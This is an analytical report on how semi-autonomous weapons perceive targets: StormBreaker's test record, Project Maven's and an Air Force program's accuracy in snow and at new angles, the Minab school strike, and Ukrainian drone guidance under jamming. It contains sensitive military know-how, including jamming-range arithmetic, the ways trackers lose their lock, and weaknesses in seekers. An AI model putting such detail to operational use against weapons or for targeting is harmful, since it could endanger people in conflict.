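StormBreaker, an American glide bomb also called the Small Diameter Bomb II, has a much narrower task than a Patriot battery, which had to classify everything that flew near it. An operator picks out a vehicle or a boat, and the bomb has to find that target at the end of its glide, even if the target has moved and cloud has covered it. Because an operator selects the target, the bomb fits the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. It is probably the best public evidence that careful engineering and a narrow task can make perception dependable in bad weather.

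The bomb weighs 250 pounds (113 kilograms) and glides on wings that unfold after release. Raytheon, now part of RTX, has developed it since 2010 for the US Air Force and Navy. Most of the evidence about it comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses weapons independently of the programmes that buy them. The planned stock is 26,610 bombs, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2023. (The US fiscal year ends on 30 September.)

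### Three sensors and three kinds of attack

The seeker in the bomb's nose combines a millimetre-wave radar, an infrared imager and a laser receiver. RTX, the manufacturer, says in *All-weather solution* that the radar detects and tracks targets through weather and the infrared imager helps to tell them apart. The laser receiver follows the spot made by a laser that an aircraft or a soldier points at the target. DOT&E's fiscal 2020 report, *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, attributes the seeker's accuracy in bad weather only to the radar.

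Crews mostly use normal attack mode, which relies on the radar and the infrared imager. The bomb first steers towards the target's reported position, using GPS and an inertial unit that adds up the bomb's own movements. On the way, the launching aircraft or another party, such as a ground controller, sends it new positions by radio data link and can redirect it or cancel the attack. Near the target, the seeker searches around the latest position, and the software locates the target, classifies it and steers the bomb into it. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II*, for fiscal 2021, describes the seeker as identifying the target "if able", which suggests that the bomb can attack without a firm identification.

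The updates matter because a long glide takes minutes. A lorry travelling at 50 km/h covers about 830 metres in a minute, so without an update for that long it could be anywhere in a circle of 2.2 square kilometres, compared with 0.06 square kilometres after ten seconds.

In laser mode, the bomb homes in on the laser spot, so the person aiming the laser has to recognise the target. That person needs a clear view, and thick cloud or fog scatters the beam. In coordinate mode, the bomb flies to a fixed position, which works in bad weather but mainly suits stationary targets. Only normal mode depends on the bomb's own ability to find a moving vehicle in bad weather.

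### What the tests counted

The largest published trial was the operational testing, with typical users in realistic conditions, from the F-15E fighter between June 2018 and May 2019. DOT&E's *SDB II*, for fiscal 2019, lists 59 releases: 43 in normal mode, 8 in laser mode and 8 in coordinate mode. DOT&E counted 45 successes, 9 failures and 5 "no tests", in which something artificial about the test spoiled the result. The success rate was therefore 83% of the 54 valid releases. The test's scoring board also counted as failures two releases in which a ground controller's non-standard equipment had sent faulty guidance, which lowers the rate to 80%.

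These successes measure "free-flight reliability", or whether the bomb worked properly after release, rather than hits. A bomb can work properly and still miss because someone sent it the wrong position. DOT&E's *SDB II* for fiscal 2018 also gives the hits for the first 31 releases. All 7 bombs in laser mode hit the laser spot, while 2 of the 3 in coordinate mode and 15 of the 21 (71%) in normal mode hit their targets.

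Three of the six normal-mode misses happened because the bomb did not receive correct updates. A planning error cut off the updates in one case, and wrong encryption keys cut them off in another. In the third, corrupted updates left the target outside the seeker's field of view. An electrical fault sent a fourth bomb out of control, and the other two misses were still under review.

Over the whole trial, DOT&E gave these causes for the nine failures:

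| Cause | Failures | Fix by the fiscal 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker or its algorithms | 3 | In the next software release |
| Electrical disturbance after the seeker's cover came off | 2 | In the next software release |
| Encryption software | 2 | In the next software release |
| Seeker dome damaged by its own cover | 1 | Change to the cover's release nearly final |
| Gyroscope in the inertial unit | 1 | Cause still under analysis |

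Only the three seeker or algorithm failures clearly concern perception, and DOT&E does not report the weather or target type for them.

### Weather, jamming and decoys

Before the operational trial, the Air Force dropped 31 bombs in tests designed to be more realistic than the manufacturer's. Testers degraded or blocked GPS, made vehicles stop and start, and set out decoys and confusing objects to stress the classification software. They also tried "simple denial and deception measures", which DOT&E does not describe. Of the 31 drops, 25 succeeded and 6 failed. None of the published causes of failure involves a decoy, but DOT&E doesn't say how many of the bombs faced one. The later trial showed that the bomb could operate in all three modes while GPS was jammed. The reports mention no jamming of the seeker's radar or the data link.

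Three of the six problems in the earlier tests involved stationary targets. DOT&E does not explain why these were harder, but one likely reason is that radar cannot use motion to distinguish a parked vehicle from the ground. The Air Force changed the software and how crews used the bomb, and the operational trial confirmed an improvement.

There is less evidence of how well the bomb works in bad weather than its reputation suggests. Aircraft carried the seeker on more than 2,260 runs over targets, in what DOT&E calls a wide variety of terrain and environmental conditions. The seeker ran for 483 hours without a failure, but that means the equipment kept working, not that it found every target. DOT&E's entries for fiscal 2018 to 2025 give no success rate for rain, cloud or fog, and no visibility figures.

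DOT&E put its detailed assessment of the F-15E trial in a classified report in July 2020. Publicly, it concluded that StormBreaker is operationally effective when used from the F-15E. That judgement deserves weight because DOT&E had the full data and has freely criticised other parts of the programme. But outsiders still can't tell from it how much worse the bomb performs in fog than in clear air.

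Raytheon made a stronger claim when it announced the end of the test drops. ASDNews' *Raytheon StormBreaker Smart Weapon Completes Operational Testing* (2019) reported that the company described the bomb as able to destroy moving targets in adverse weather. Kim Ernzen, a Raytheon vice-president, went further in Mönch's *New Weapon Hits Moving Targets in Adverse Weather*, predicting that the weapon would "make adverse weather irrelevant", but the public test results don't support a claim that strong.

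### From the F-15E to other aircraft

The Air Force approved the bomb for the F-15E in September 2020, after 138 flight tests, according to The Aviationist's *StormBreaker SDB II Achieves 100% Success Rate During F-35C Testing* (2024). The Air Force declared initial operational capability in September 2022, meaning it considered the bomb ready for its first regular use.

All four missions to test the same bomb on the Navy's F/A-18E/F Super Hornet in fiscal 2021 were unsuccessful. DOT&E blamed three on configuration errors, failures to join the data link and faults in the aircraft's software, and was still analysing the fourth. The Navy began limited use in October 2023, before finishing the tests. In fiscal 2024 the bomb performed as expected against one stationary and one moving target on land, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)* for that year.

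The last two tests, against moving targets at sea, took nine attempts. Bad weather at the test range was the sole reason for three unsuccessful attempts and contributed to a fourth, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). DOT&E does not say how the weather interfered. Test ranges have their own safety and observation requirements, so these attempts do not show whether the seeker works in such weather. The Navy completed both tests in April 2025, but only one succeeded. DOT&E does not say why the other did not.

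The Navy has since declared initial operational capability on the Super Hornet, as Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Declares Initial Operational Capability for SDB II on Super Hornet* (2026) reported in February. US fighters had already used the bomb against Houthi sites in Yemen in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. The bomb is therefore in service, but we can learn little from this about how well it perceives targets without knowing how many were released, at what targets and in what weather.

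The F-35 is further behind. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)* for fiscal 2022 describes eight Navy releases from the F-35B that year, but these allowed only one bomb at a time and no control by data link after release. Software delays and integration problems then prevented any operational tests from the F-35 in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The 100% in The Aviationist's headline therefore can't come from operational testing in those years. The programme now expects initial operational capability on the F-35 in fiscal 2027.

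Several gaps remain on every aircraft. Safety rules at the test ranges have kept recent test releases below the maximum range the programme requires. DOT&E judged the 2019 cyber tests inadequate, partly because the test bomb did not represent the production version, and the programme had still not remedied this by March 2026. In 2019, a team from Sandia National Laboratories studied ways to attack the seeker, but DOT&E's later public entries don't give the team's findings. An engineering test in 2024 revealed a fault in the targeting software, and the Pentagon plans to check the correction during the F-35 tests.

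### Sensor fusion and shared causes of failure

StormBreaker uses sensor fusion to combine radar with an infrared imager, and the benefit depends on how the software combines their outputs. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of targets and reports a false target in 5% of encounters. If their errors are independent, two simple rules for combining the outputs give very different results.

| Rule | Misses | False detections |
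|---|---|---|
| Accept a target if either sensor reports it | 1% | 9.75% |
| Accept a target only if both sensors report it | 19% | 0.25% |

The "either" rule suits a weapon that must not let a target escape, while the "both" rule suits one that must not hit the wrong thing. RTX says StormBreaker's sensors share targeting information, but this doesn't establish where the weapon falls between the two rules.

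The 1% in the table holds only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that one condition, such as a violent downpour, blinds both sensors in 5% of encounters, and that in the other 95% each still misses 10% independently. Under the "either" rule,

joint miss rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0595

or about 6%, six times the rate for independent sensors. This is a common-cause failure, and better sensors of the same kind hardly reduce it. A third sensor that the downpour also blinds would lower the rate only to 5.1%. Keeping two sensors but cutting each one's independent misses from 10% to 1% would lower it to 5.0%. To do better, engineers need a sensor with a different weakness, or a weapon that recognises the condition and breaks off.

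Radar and infrared work well together in fog, which hardly affects radar, but less well in heavy rain, which impairs both. When fog blocks the infrared imager, the radar can still track a moving object, but it gives the software less detail for recognising the object.

In the F-15E trial, six of the nine failures had causes that no extra sensor could have removed. A damaged dome or an electrical disturbance can disable the whole seeker, and encryption and gyroscope faults affect the bomb's data and navigation. Even with a perfect seeker and perfect algorithms, the success rate would have been 48 out of 54, or 89%. A wrong target position also affects every sensor, because it points them all at the wrong place.

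### How much the bomb has to recognise

DOT&E found that StormBreaker performs well against moving targets in normal mode "if it receives valid targeting data". To provide that data, people decide that a target exists, choose it and keep the search area small by updating its position. The software then has to pick out one object among perhaps a handful, whereas Patriot faced thousands of friendly flights for every missile. The test record therefore supports using a seeker to pick out a target that people have already found, but it is much weaker evidence for a weapon that searches a wide area and chooses its own targets.

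The published categories are also very broad. The only classification result in DOT&E's entries for fiscal 2018 to 2025 is that the software correctly told wheeled from tracked vehicles in 19 of 22 flight tests. The other three tests "had failures", but DOT&E does not say whether the software chose the wrong category or something else went wrong. DOT&E also assessed whether the warhead would destroy six kinds of target, using stand-ins for older tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, anti-aircraft guns, missile launchers, rocket launchers and small patrol boats, but those results do not show whether the seeker can tell them apart.

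Telling wheels from tracks does not separate military from civilian vehicles. Bulldozers and many excavators have tracks, while army lorries and many rocket launchers have wheels. The classified material may describe finer categories, but no public result shows that StormBreaker can recognise a civilian vehicle and avoid it. The crew or controller has to make that distinction before release and keep watching until impact, though thick cloud may prevent them from seeing a bus pull up beside the target.

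Planners can protect a known place by drawing an exclusion zone, an area that the bomb must not attack. The F-15E trial showed that these zones work and that operators can override them. But planning took more than 50 minutes per bomb on average, against a requirement of 5 minutes. DOT&E blamed much of the delay on entering encryption data and a poor process for creating the zones. The zones are also fixed, so they do not protect a bus once it drives out of them.

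## Project Maven and a US Air Force test: accuracy lost in snow and at new angles

StormBreaker works only if someone has already found the right target for it. US forces now do much of that searching with Maven, a software system that picks out military objects in satellite and drone images and helps staff plan strikes. Maven neither steers nor fires weapons, but its mistakes can end up on a target list. In figures from 2024, it recognised tanks less often than soldiers did and lost about half its accuracy in snow. In 2021, an Air Force general described a worse result from a different program, which was right about a quarter of the time while reporting 90% confidence.

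### What Maven does and where a person decides

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage of Middle Eastern battlefields for militants' hideouts. Palantir has since expanded it into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone images with radar signals, intercepted communications and other reports on a single display. Computer-vision software marks and labels objects in the images. Other tools suggest which unit should attack, with which weapon and from what direction. From late 2024 the system also used Anthropic's language model Claude to summarise documents and rank possible targets. The accuracy figures below predate Claude's use in the system and cover only how well software recognises objects in images.

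The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists the steps soldiers practise there. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign each one to a unit and fire.

Under US doctrine a commander decides whether to strike, and officers are supposed to review every target first. It is hard to establish how closely they do so. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the degree of automation varies by task and that the extent of human oversight in the 2026 war on Iran remains unclear. By the time a person decides, software has selected much of what appears on the screen.

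### What the 2024 figures leave out

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Later accounts differ slightly on how far Maven's accuracy fell in bad weather. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results*, gives 30% in snow, while Air Force Times gives "below 30%" for bad weather or poor visibility in general.

Neither account defines a correct identification. The 60% could be Maven's recall (60 of 100 tanks found) or its precision (60 of 100 "tank" labels right). Testers might instead have cut 100 tanks out of the images and had the software only label them, in which case the score would leave out any tanks the software failed to notice.

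The number and type of images are also unknown. York mentions only "various types of imaging data", which could include radar as well as photographs. If the snow figure came from 6 correct answers in 20 images, the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. With 150 correct answers in 500 images, the range would be about 26% to 34%. There is no figure for soldiers in snow, so we can't tell whether snow widened Maven's disadvantage or made the soldiers less accurate too.

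Snow could reduce accuracy this much because it covers the upper surfaces of a vehicle, which are most of what a camera captures from above, and changes the background. Snowy tanks must also have been rare in footage from the Middle East, where Maven began, much as buses were rarer than cars in the training pictures that Mahin and colleagues used. The published accounts give no cause, so this is only a likely explanation for Maven.

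These figures are old, and Maven may well do better now, because image recognition has improved a great deal since then. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an even older figure of about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into Maven's first combat trials. The later figure of 60% does not show that Maven got worse, because the objects and probably the images were different. The 2026 accounts by Klare and RUSI contain no newer measurement, and Air Force Times was still quoting the 2024 figures in 2026. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg has made Maven a programme of record and told all the services to adopt it, although there is no public evidence of how well it now works in snow.

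### The Air Force test

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the other result at a public event, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle, and it did this well. The testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which was almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" in this second test.

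A change of angle can hide most of the features a recognition program was trained to detect. If a camera looks down at an angle *a* below the horizontal, an upright surface of height *h* appears *h* cos *a* tall. The side of a launcher 3 metres high appears 2.6 metres tall at 30 degrees, but only 26 centimetres tall at 85 degrees. At the steeper angle, the wheels, cab door and missile profile nearly vanish, and the image mostly shows the roof, which rarely appeared in the program's training images.

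The test can't show how much of the loss came from the angle, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed at the same time. Simpson also gave no sample size and no exact score for the original view. The 25% figure came from a test with different data, not from use in the field, although Air Force Times later described it as accuracy "in real conditions".

Simpson blamed the training data. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians from every side, but few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from a chosen angle. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial training pictures from real ones. These can fill a gap, such as a missing overhead view, only if developers have noticed it.

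### Why 90% confidence gave no protection

Among 100 detections with a stated confidence of 90%, a calibrated system makes about 10 errors. The Air Force program made about 75. Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", which could also mean that it reported high confidence in 90 of 100 cases. Even then, at most 25 of those 90 could have been right, so at least 65 were wrong.

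In the calibration error from the first section, a confidence group that contains *n* of the *N* detections counts in proportion to its size:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (*n* / *N*) × |share right − average confidence|

With all its detections in one group, the Air Force program has a calibration error of |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, which is worse than the 0.58 that Mahin and colleagues measured for their worst-calibrated detector at night.

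An average can hide a failure of this size. Suppose a test set contains 900 detections from the familiar angle and 100 from overhead, all made with 90% confidence. If 810 of the familiar detections and 25 of the overhead ones are correct, overall accuracy is 83.5% and the calibration error is only 0.065. The system looks fairly well calibrated, although three-quarters of its overhead detections are wrong. Testers therefore have to calculate the error separately for each angle, sensor and kind of weather.

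The cause lies partly in how a network computes confidence. It gives each possible label a score and compares the scores. With two labels, such as "missile" and "lorry", and a difference *d* between their scores,

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

A difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The formula measures only how much better one label fits than the other, not whether the picture resembles either. Training also tends to keep increasing *d* on the training pictures even after the network labels them correctly, which encourages overconfidence.

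A confidence threshold therefore fails when a program is confident in wrong detections. The Air Force program's detections would have passed the 90% threshold from the example in the first section, and three in four would have been wrong. A higher threshold helps only if wrong detections score lower than right ones. If both kinds score alike, discarding half of 100 detections leaves about 12 right and 38 wrong, which is the same error rate. Simpson did not say how the scores were distributed.

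### Correcting confidence when conditions change

The best remedy depends on what has changed. If only the mix of objects has changed, a simple correction works. For example, suppose a recogniser trained on equal numbers of tanks and lorries gives a 90% probability that an object is a tank, which is odds of 9 to 1. Where lorries outnumber tanks by 9 to 1, the odds fall to 1 to 1 and the correct probability is 50%. This correction works only if someone knows the new mix and both vehicles still look as they did in training. It therefore fails when an overhead view or fresh snow changes how they look.

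The simplest general correction, called temperature scaling, divides every score difference *d* by a constant that engineers choose using labelled test pictures. Dividing by 2 turns 90% confidence into 75%. If the program was already well calibrated on familiar pictures, the best constant is 1, which changes nothing. With two labels, no positive constant can lower confidence in the preferred label below 50%, so this method could not have produced an accurate 25%.

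Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This often helps with unfamiliar images, because networks that agree on the training data may give different answers elsewhere. But if all of them were trained only on oblique views, they may make the same mistake.

A novelty detector uses the network's internal description of a picture to measure how much the picture differs from the training pictures. It can reject a picture even when the network's confidence is high. A near-vertical view should be easy to reject, but light snow or thin fog is harder because the change is gradual. A strict detector will also reject many ordinary pictures, so this method has its own trade-off between misses and false alarms.

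With conformal prediction, the system reports a set of labels, such as "tank or lorry", that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right one in at least 90% of cases. Engineers set the size of these sets using labelled examples, and the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as those examples. Images taken from a new angle violate that assumption, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

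The most dependable check is to label a few pictures from the new conditions and count the errors. If the Air Force program had been right 90% of the time, it would have had less than a one in 100,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer right out of 20. At its actual accuracy, it would have got about 5 right. Engineers could then lower its stated confidence to 25%, and a weapon with a 90% threshold would stop firing on its detections. That would be much safer, but the program still couldn't recognise missiles from overhead. The check also covers only conditions for which someone has labelled pictures.

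A detector can lose accuracy without becoming overconfident, as the YOLO detectors did in the street tests at night. So the Air Force result shows that overconfidence can occur under distribution shift, but it doesn't measure how badly calibrated Maven or any other system is.

### The Minab school: an old label on a building

Sometimes an object's use changes while its appearance stays much the same. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a US Tomahawk strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

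The school building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A comparison of satellite images shows the change. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An image from December 2025, described in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), shows people standing in front of the walled-off school.

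An American analyst also noticed the change and recorded in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises these findings from the Los Angeles Times and adds that, according to the New York Times, the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that they had kept revalidating the school as a military target.

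Senior commanders had another chance to stop the strike, but for "expediency" they bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026. The Air Force program, unlike these databases, did not flag its own uncertainty.

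A better sensor would not have prevented the strike, because the missile flew to the coordinates it received. Satellite images already showed that the building had become a school, but the process for using those images to update the target list failed. A fresh comparison of old and new images could have saved the school, but only if someone had ordered it and acted on the result.

The role of AI is less settled. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. It said the compound probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades. But Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without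 adequate human supervision. Crust News, a site hostile to the Trump administration, says Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's almost finished investigation attributes the error to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI.

These accounts are compatible if people entered the wrong label and software then passed it on, ranked it or made it look checked. The evidence for outdated data is much stronger because it comes from several news organisations with their own sources and fits the satellite images. None of the accounts says that image-recognition software mistook the school for a military building. In mid-October the Pentagon was still withholding its report, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would not be released until at least after the 3 November elections.

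### Can human review make up for the errors?

Supporters of systems like Maven reply that nobody proposes to use the software alone. It can search far more images than people can, and people can reject its mistakes, so the two together should do better than either one. The published figures can show what this depends on, but not whether it is true, because they cover soldiers alone and Maven alone but not soldiers using Maven.

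This example assumes that 1,000 tanks are spread evenly across a large collection of images, that the published rates measure recall, and that soldiers and Maven miss tanks independently. It also assumes, generously, that snow does not affect the soldiers.

| Arrangement | Tanks found, clear | Tanks found, snow |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers search every image | 840 | 840 |
| Soldiers have time for a tenth of the images | 84 | 84 |
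| Maven searches alone | 600 | 300 |
| Soldiers check only what Maven detects | 504 | 252 |
| Soldiers and Maven both search every image | 936 | 888 |

In clear conditions, reviewers who see only Maven's detections find six times as many tanks as soldiers who are short of time, so the reply is right about speed. But they find far fewer than soldiers who have time to look at everything, because reviewers can't find the tanks that Maven missed. Two full searches give the best result but take up most of the time saved.

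Review does more to remove false detections. If a reviewer judges each of the Air Force program's 100 detections independently and is right 84% of the time, they approve 21 correct detections and 12 wrong ones, which reduces the wrong share from 75% to 36%. If the reviewer hurriedly approves half of the detections without looking and judges the rest as before, they approve 23 correct detections and about 44 wrong ones, so 65% are wrong. A stated confidence of 90% gives reviewers a reason to hurry. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warned Albergotti of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

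Speed adds to that pressure. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. Staff had chosen many of these in advance and may have had much longer to check each one, but the warnings at Minab show that time for planning does not guarantee a check. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten battle plans in about eight seconds while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to ThreatBeat. If a person needed two minutes to check each AI plan, producing and checking all ten would take longer than the human planning did.

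In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Cropsey argues that human review works best when the task is narrow enough for people to recognize a sensible answer, and describes people who second-guess the software as a kind of safety net. Ukrainian companies that build drones with onboard recognition told Air Force Times that an operator makes the final decision to strike. That operator can at least look at the target, whereas a reviewer who checks a target against the database it came from will find a match even if the database is wrong.

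The reviewers at Minab probably had this problem. According to Albergotti, people would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, but without older photographs for comparison they would have had little reason to doubt the entry. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare the images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did. It seems more promising to have software first compare every target with recent images and public maps, and then have people investigate the differences. Some targeting experts have proposed such automatic checks, according to The Decoder.

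Someone still has to investigate what the software flags. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one, according to an official quoted by The Intercept (2026).

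## Ukraine's drones: holding a target under jamming, fog and cold

A Ukrainian drone pilot can usually watch the target through the attacking drone's camera, but Russian jamming often cuts the connection in the last seconds of the flight. Terminal guidance, running onboard, steers the drone towards a target already locked on, so it can finish the attack without the pilot. Ukrainian soldiers and companies report that this raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, while one drone maker says that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets. Both claims can be true, because following an object that a person has marked is much easier than finding one that an enemy has hidden. By late 2026 Ukraine was using terminal guidance widely, but most of the evidence on how well it works still came from the people who make and use it.

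Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target while watching live video. Ukraine produced more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). The report, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews. Because the pilot selects the target, an FPV drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous under the US definition, unlike some newer Russian drones that choose their own targets.

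### How jamming cuts the connection

An FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. At the drone's receiver,

jammer strength / pilot strength = (jammer power / pilot power) × (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

so a weak jammer near the drone can drown out a strong transmitter far away. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away, a jammer that puts only a thousandth of the pilot's power into the drone's channel matches the pilot's signal at about 316 metres. CSIS gives a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres for the portable jammers that protect valuable Russian equipment. Larger jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas.

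Hills and buildings also block the signal as a drone descends, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones. Satellite links depend on the company that runs them. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that in November 2026, speed restrictions on the Starshield satellite service disrupted Ukrainian crews who hunt Russian attack drones.

Even a short interruption matters when the target is moving. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its connection 300 metres from a lorry travelling at 36 km/h. In the 15 seconds the drone needs to arrive, the lorry covers 150 metres, so a drone that only held its last course would miss. Signal delay can also cause problems while the connection is working. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which the same lorry would travel 20 to 30 metres.

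In 2024, Russian forces began to use a simpler solution, drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that the cable had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in edge cases.

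### How the drone takes over

CSIS describes the procedure for VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot flies towards the target area while watching an indicator of signal quality. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. After finding a target and confirming it on the video, the pilot locks on and the software steers the rest of the way. While the connection lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance towards thinner armour.

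A portable jammer is much less effective if the pilot locks on to the target from outside the jammer's range. But jammers nearer the front line can cut the connection before the pilot has seen a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) attributes this point to the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who made it in 2024.

When the pilot marks an object, a simple tracker stores the patch of image around it. In each new frame, perhaps 25 times a second, it compares that patch with each position in the area where the object should now be, and takes the best match as the target's new position. A common score is the correlation between the grey levels, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for unrelated patches. The tracker usually also blends the new image into the stored one, because the object's appearance keeps changing.

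A vehicle's apparent size changes fastest at the end of the drone's approach. At 20 metres per second, a drone takes 10 seconds to close from 400 to 200 metres, and the vehicle's image doubles in width. Between 40 and 20 metres, the width doubles in one second. If the software does not update its stored picture quickly enough, it will soon be searching for a vehicle half the right size.

Motion blur does the most harm when the target takes up few pixels. A cheap camera that spreads 720 pixels across a 120-degree view has 6 pixels per degree, so a vehicle 6 metres long and 500 metres away is about 4 pixels wide. If a gust turns the drone at 60 degrees per second during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, the image smears across about 7 pixels, more than the vehicle's width. Darkness makes the blur worse because the camera needs longer exposures.

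When a vehicle passes behind a tree, the tree may become the best match for the software's stored picture of the vehicle. If the software keeps updating that picture while the vehicle is hidden, it gradually turns into a picture of the tree, and the matching score stays high. Pausing the updates avoids this error, but the vehicle may look different when it reappears. The lock can also jump between similar objects. In a convoy, for example, the next lorry may match the stored picture almost as well as the right one.

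The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show which kind of error caused the miss. Newer software uses neural networks to recognise the object itself instead of following a patch of pixels. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the Ukrainian guidance-module maker The Fourth Law, says in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that this helps when vehicles drive through shadows or soldiers hide among trees.

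A basic tracker can follow a target without identifying it, so it will follow a bus as readily as a tank. As with StormBreaker, a person has to distinguish them beforehand, and once the connection is lost, nobody can call off the attack.

### Navigating by pictures of the ground

Drones that fly far into Russia first have to cross a strip of jamming that CSIS describes as 60 kilometres wide. Without satellite navigation, an onboard computer can find the drone's position by matching the camera's view of the ground to stored satellite images and terrain data. Between matches, it estimates the drone's movement from how the ground shifts between frames. If these estimates are wrong by 2% of the distance flown, the estimated position is off by 1.2 kilometres after 60 kilometres, and one good match removes the error.

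Matching needs ground with recognisable features. Large fields and forests can look alike, and fresh snow hides many of the roads and field edges visible in a summer image. Fog and low cloud can hide the ground completely. Software can also find too few features when the drone flies high. For this reason, the American company Skydio could at first use its camera-based navigation only below 30 metres. It later raised the limit to 300 metres.

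The Kyiv Independent describes a trial in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car and sent the pictures to an attack drone, which had to find the same car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it corrected itself and reached the car without help from the operators. In combat, that delay would give air defences more time to shoot the drone down and the target more time to leave.

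### What the 70–80% counts

According to CSIS, terminal guidance and other autonomous navigation raise the rate of successful engagements from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which makes them more credible than one company's claim. However, they are estimates from people who use or sell the technology, not trial results. CSIS does not give the number of flights behind them or separate results for bad weather, moving targets or heavy jamming.

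Success here means reaching the target within a "reasonable radius". The drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily where it would do serious damage, so the figures don't measure how many tanks the drones destroyed.

The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose 60 of 100 drones get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 45 of those 60 hit. The guidance worked 75% of the time, but only 45% of launches succeeded. Bondar probably means launches, because the same study reports that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. A success rate of *p* requires an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, or 1.3 drones at 75% and 8 at 12.5%. The reported saving in drones therefore restates the success rate and does not confirm it.

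The size of the improvement depends on the pilots' skill. Elsewhere in the study, frontline operators put the usual success rate without guidance at 10–15%, but at 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. If skilled units received guidance first, their skill would explain part of the difference between the old and new rates. For a pilot who already hits 40% of the time, a 75% rate would be a little less than double, while CSIS reports a three- to fourfold gain.

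Azhnyuk reports a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, in preliminary results from one brigade that used The Fourth Law's products. This is only weak confirmation, because Bondar had also interviewed Azhnyuk. Bondar later told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

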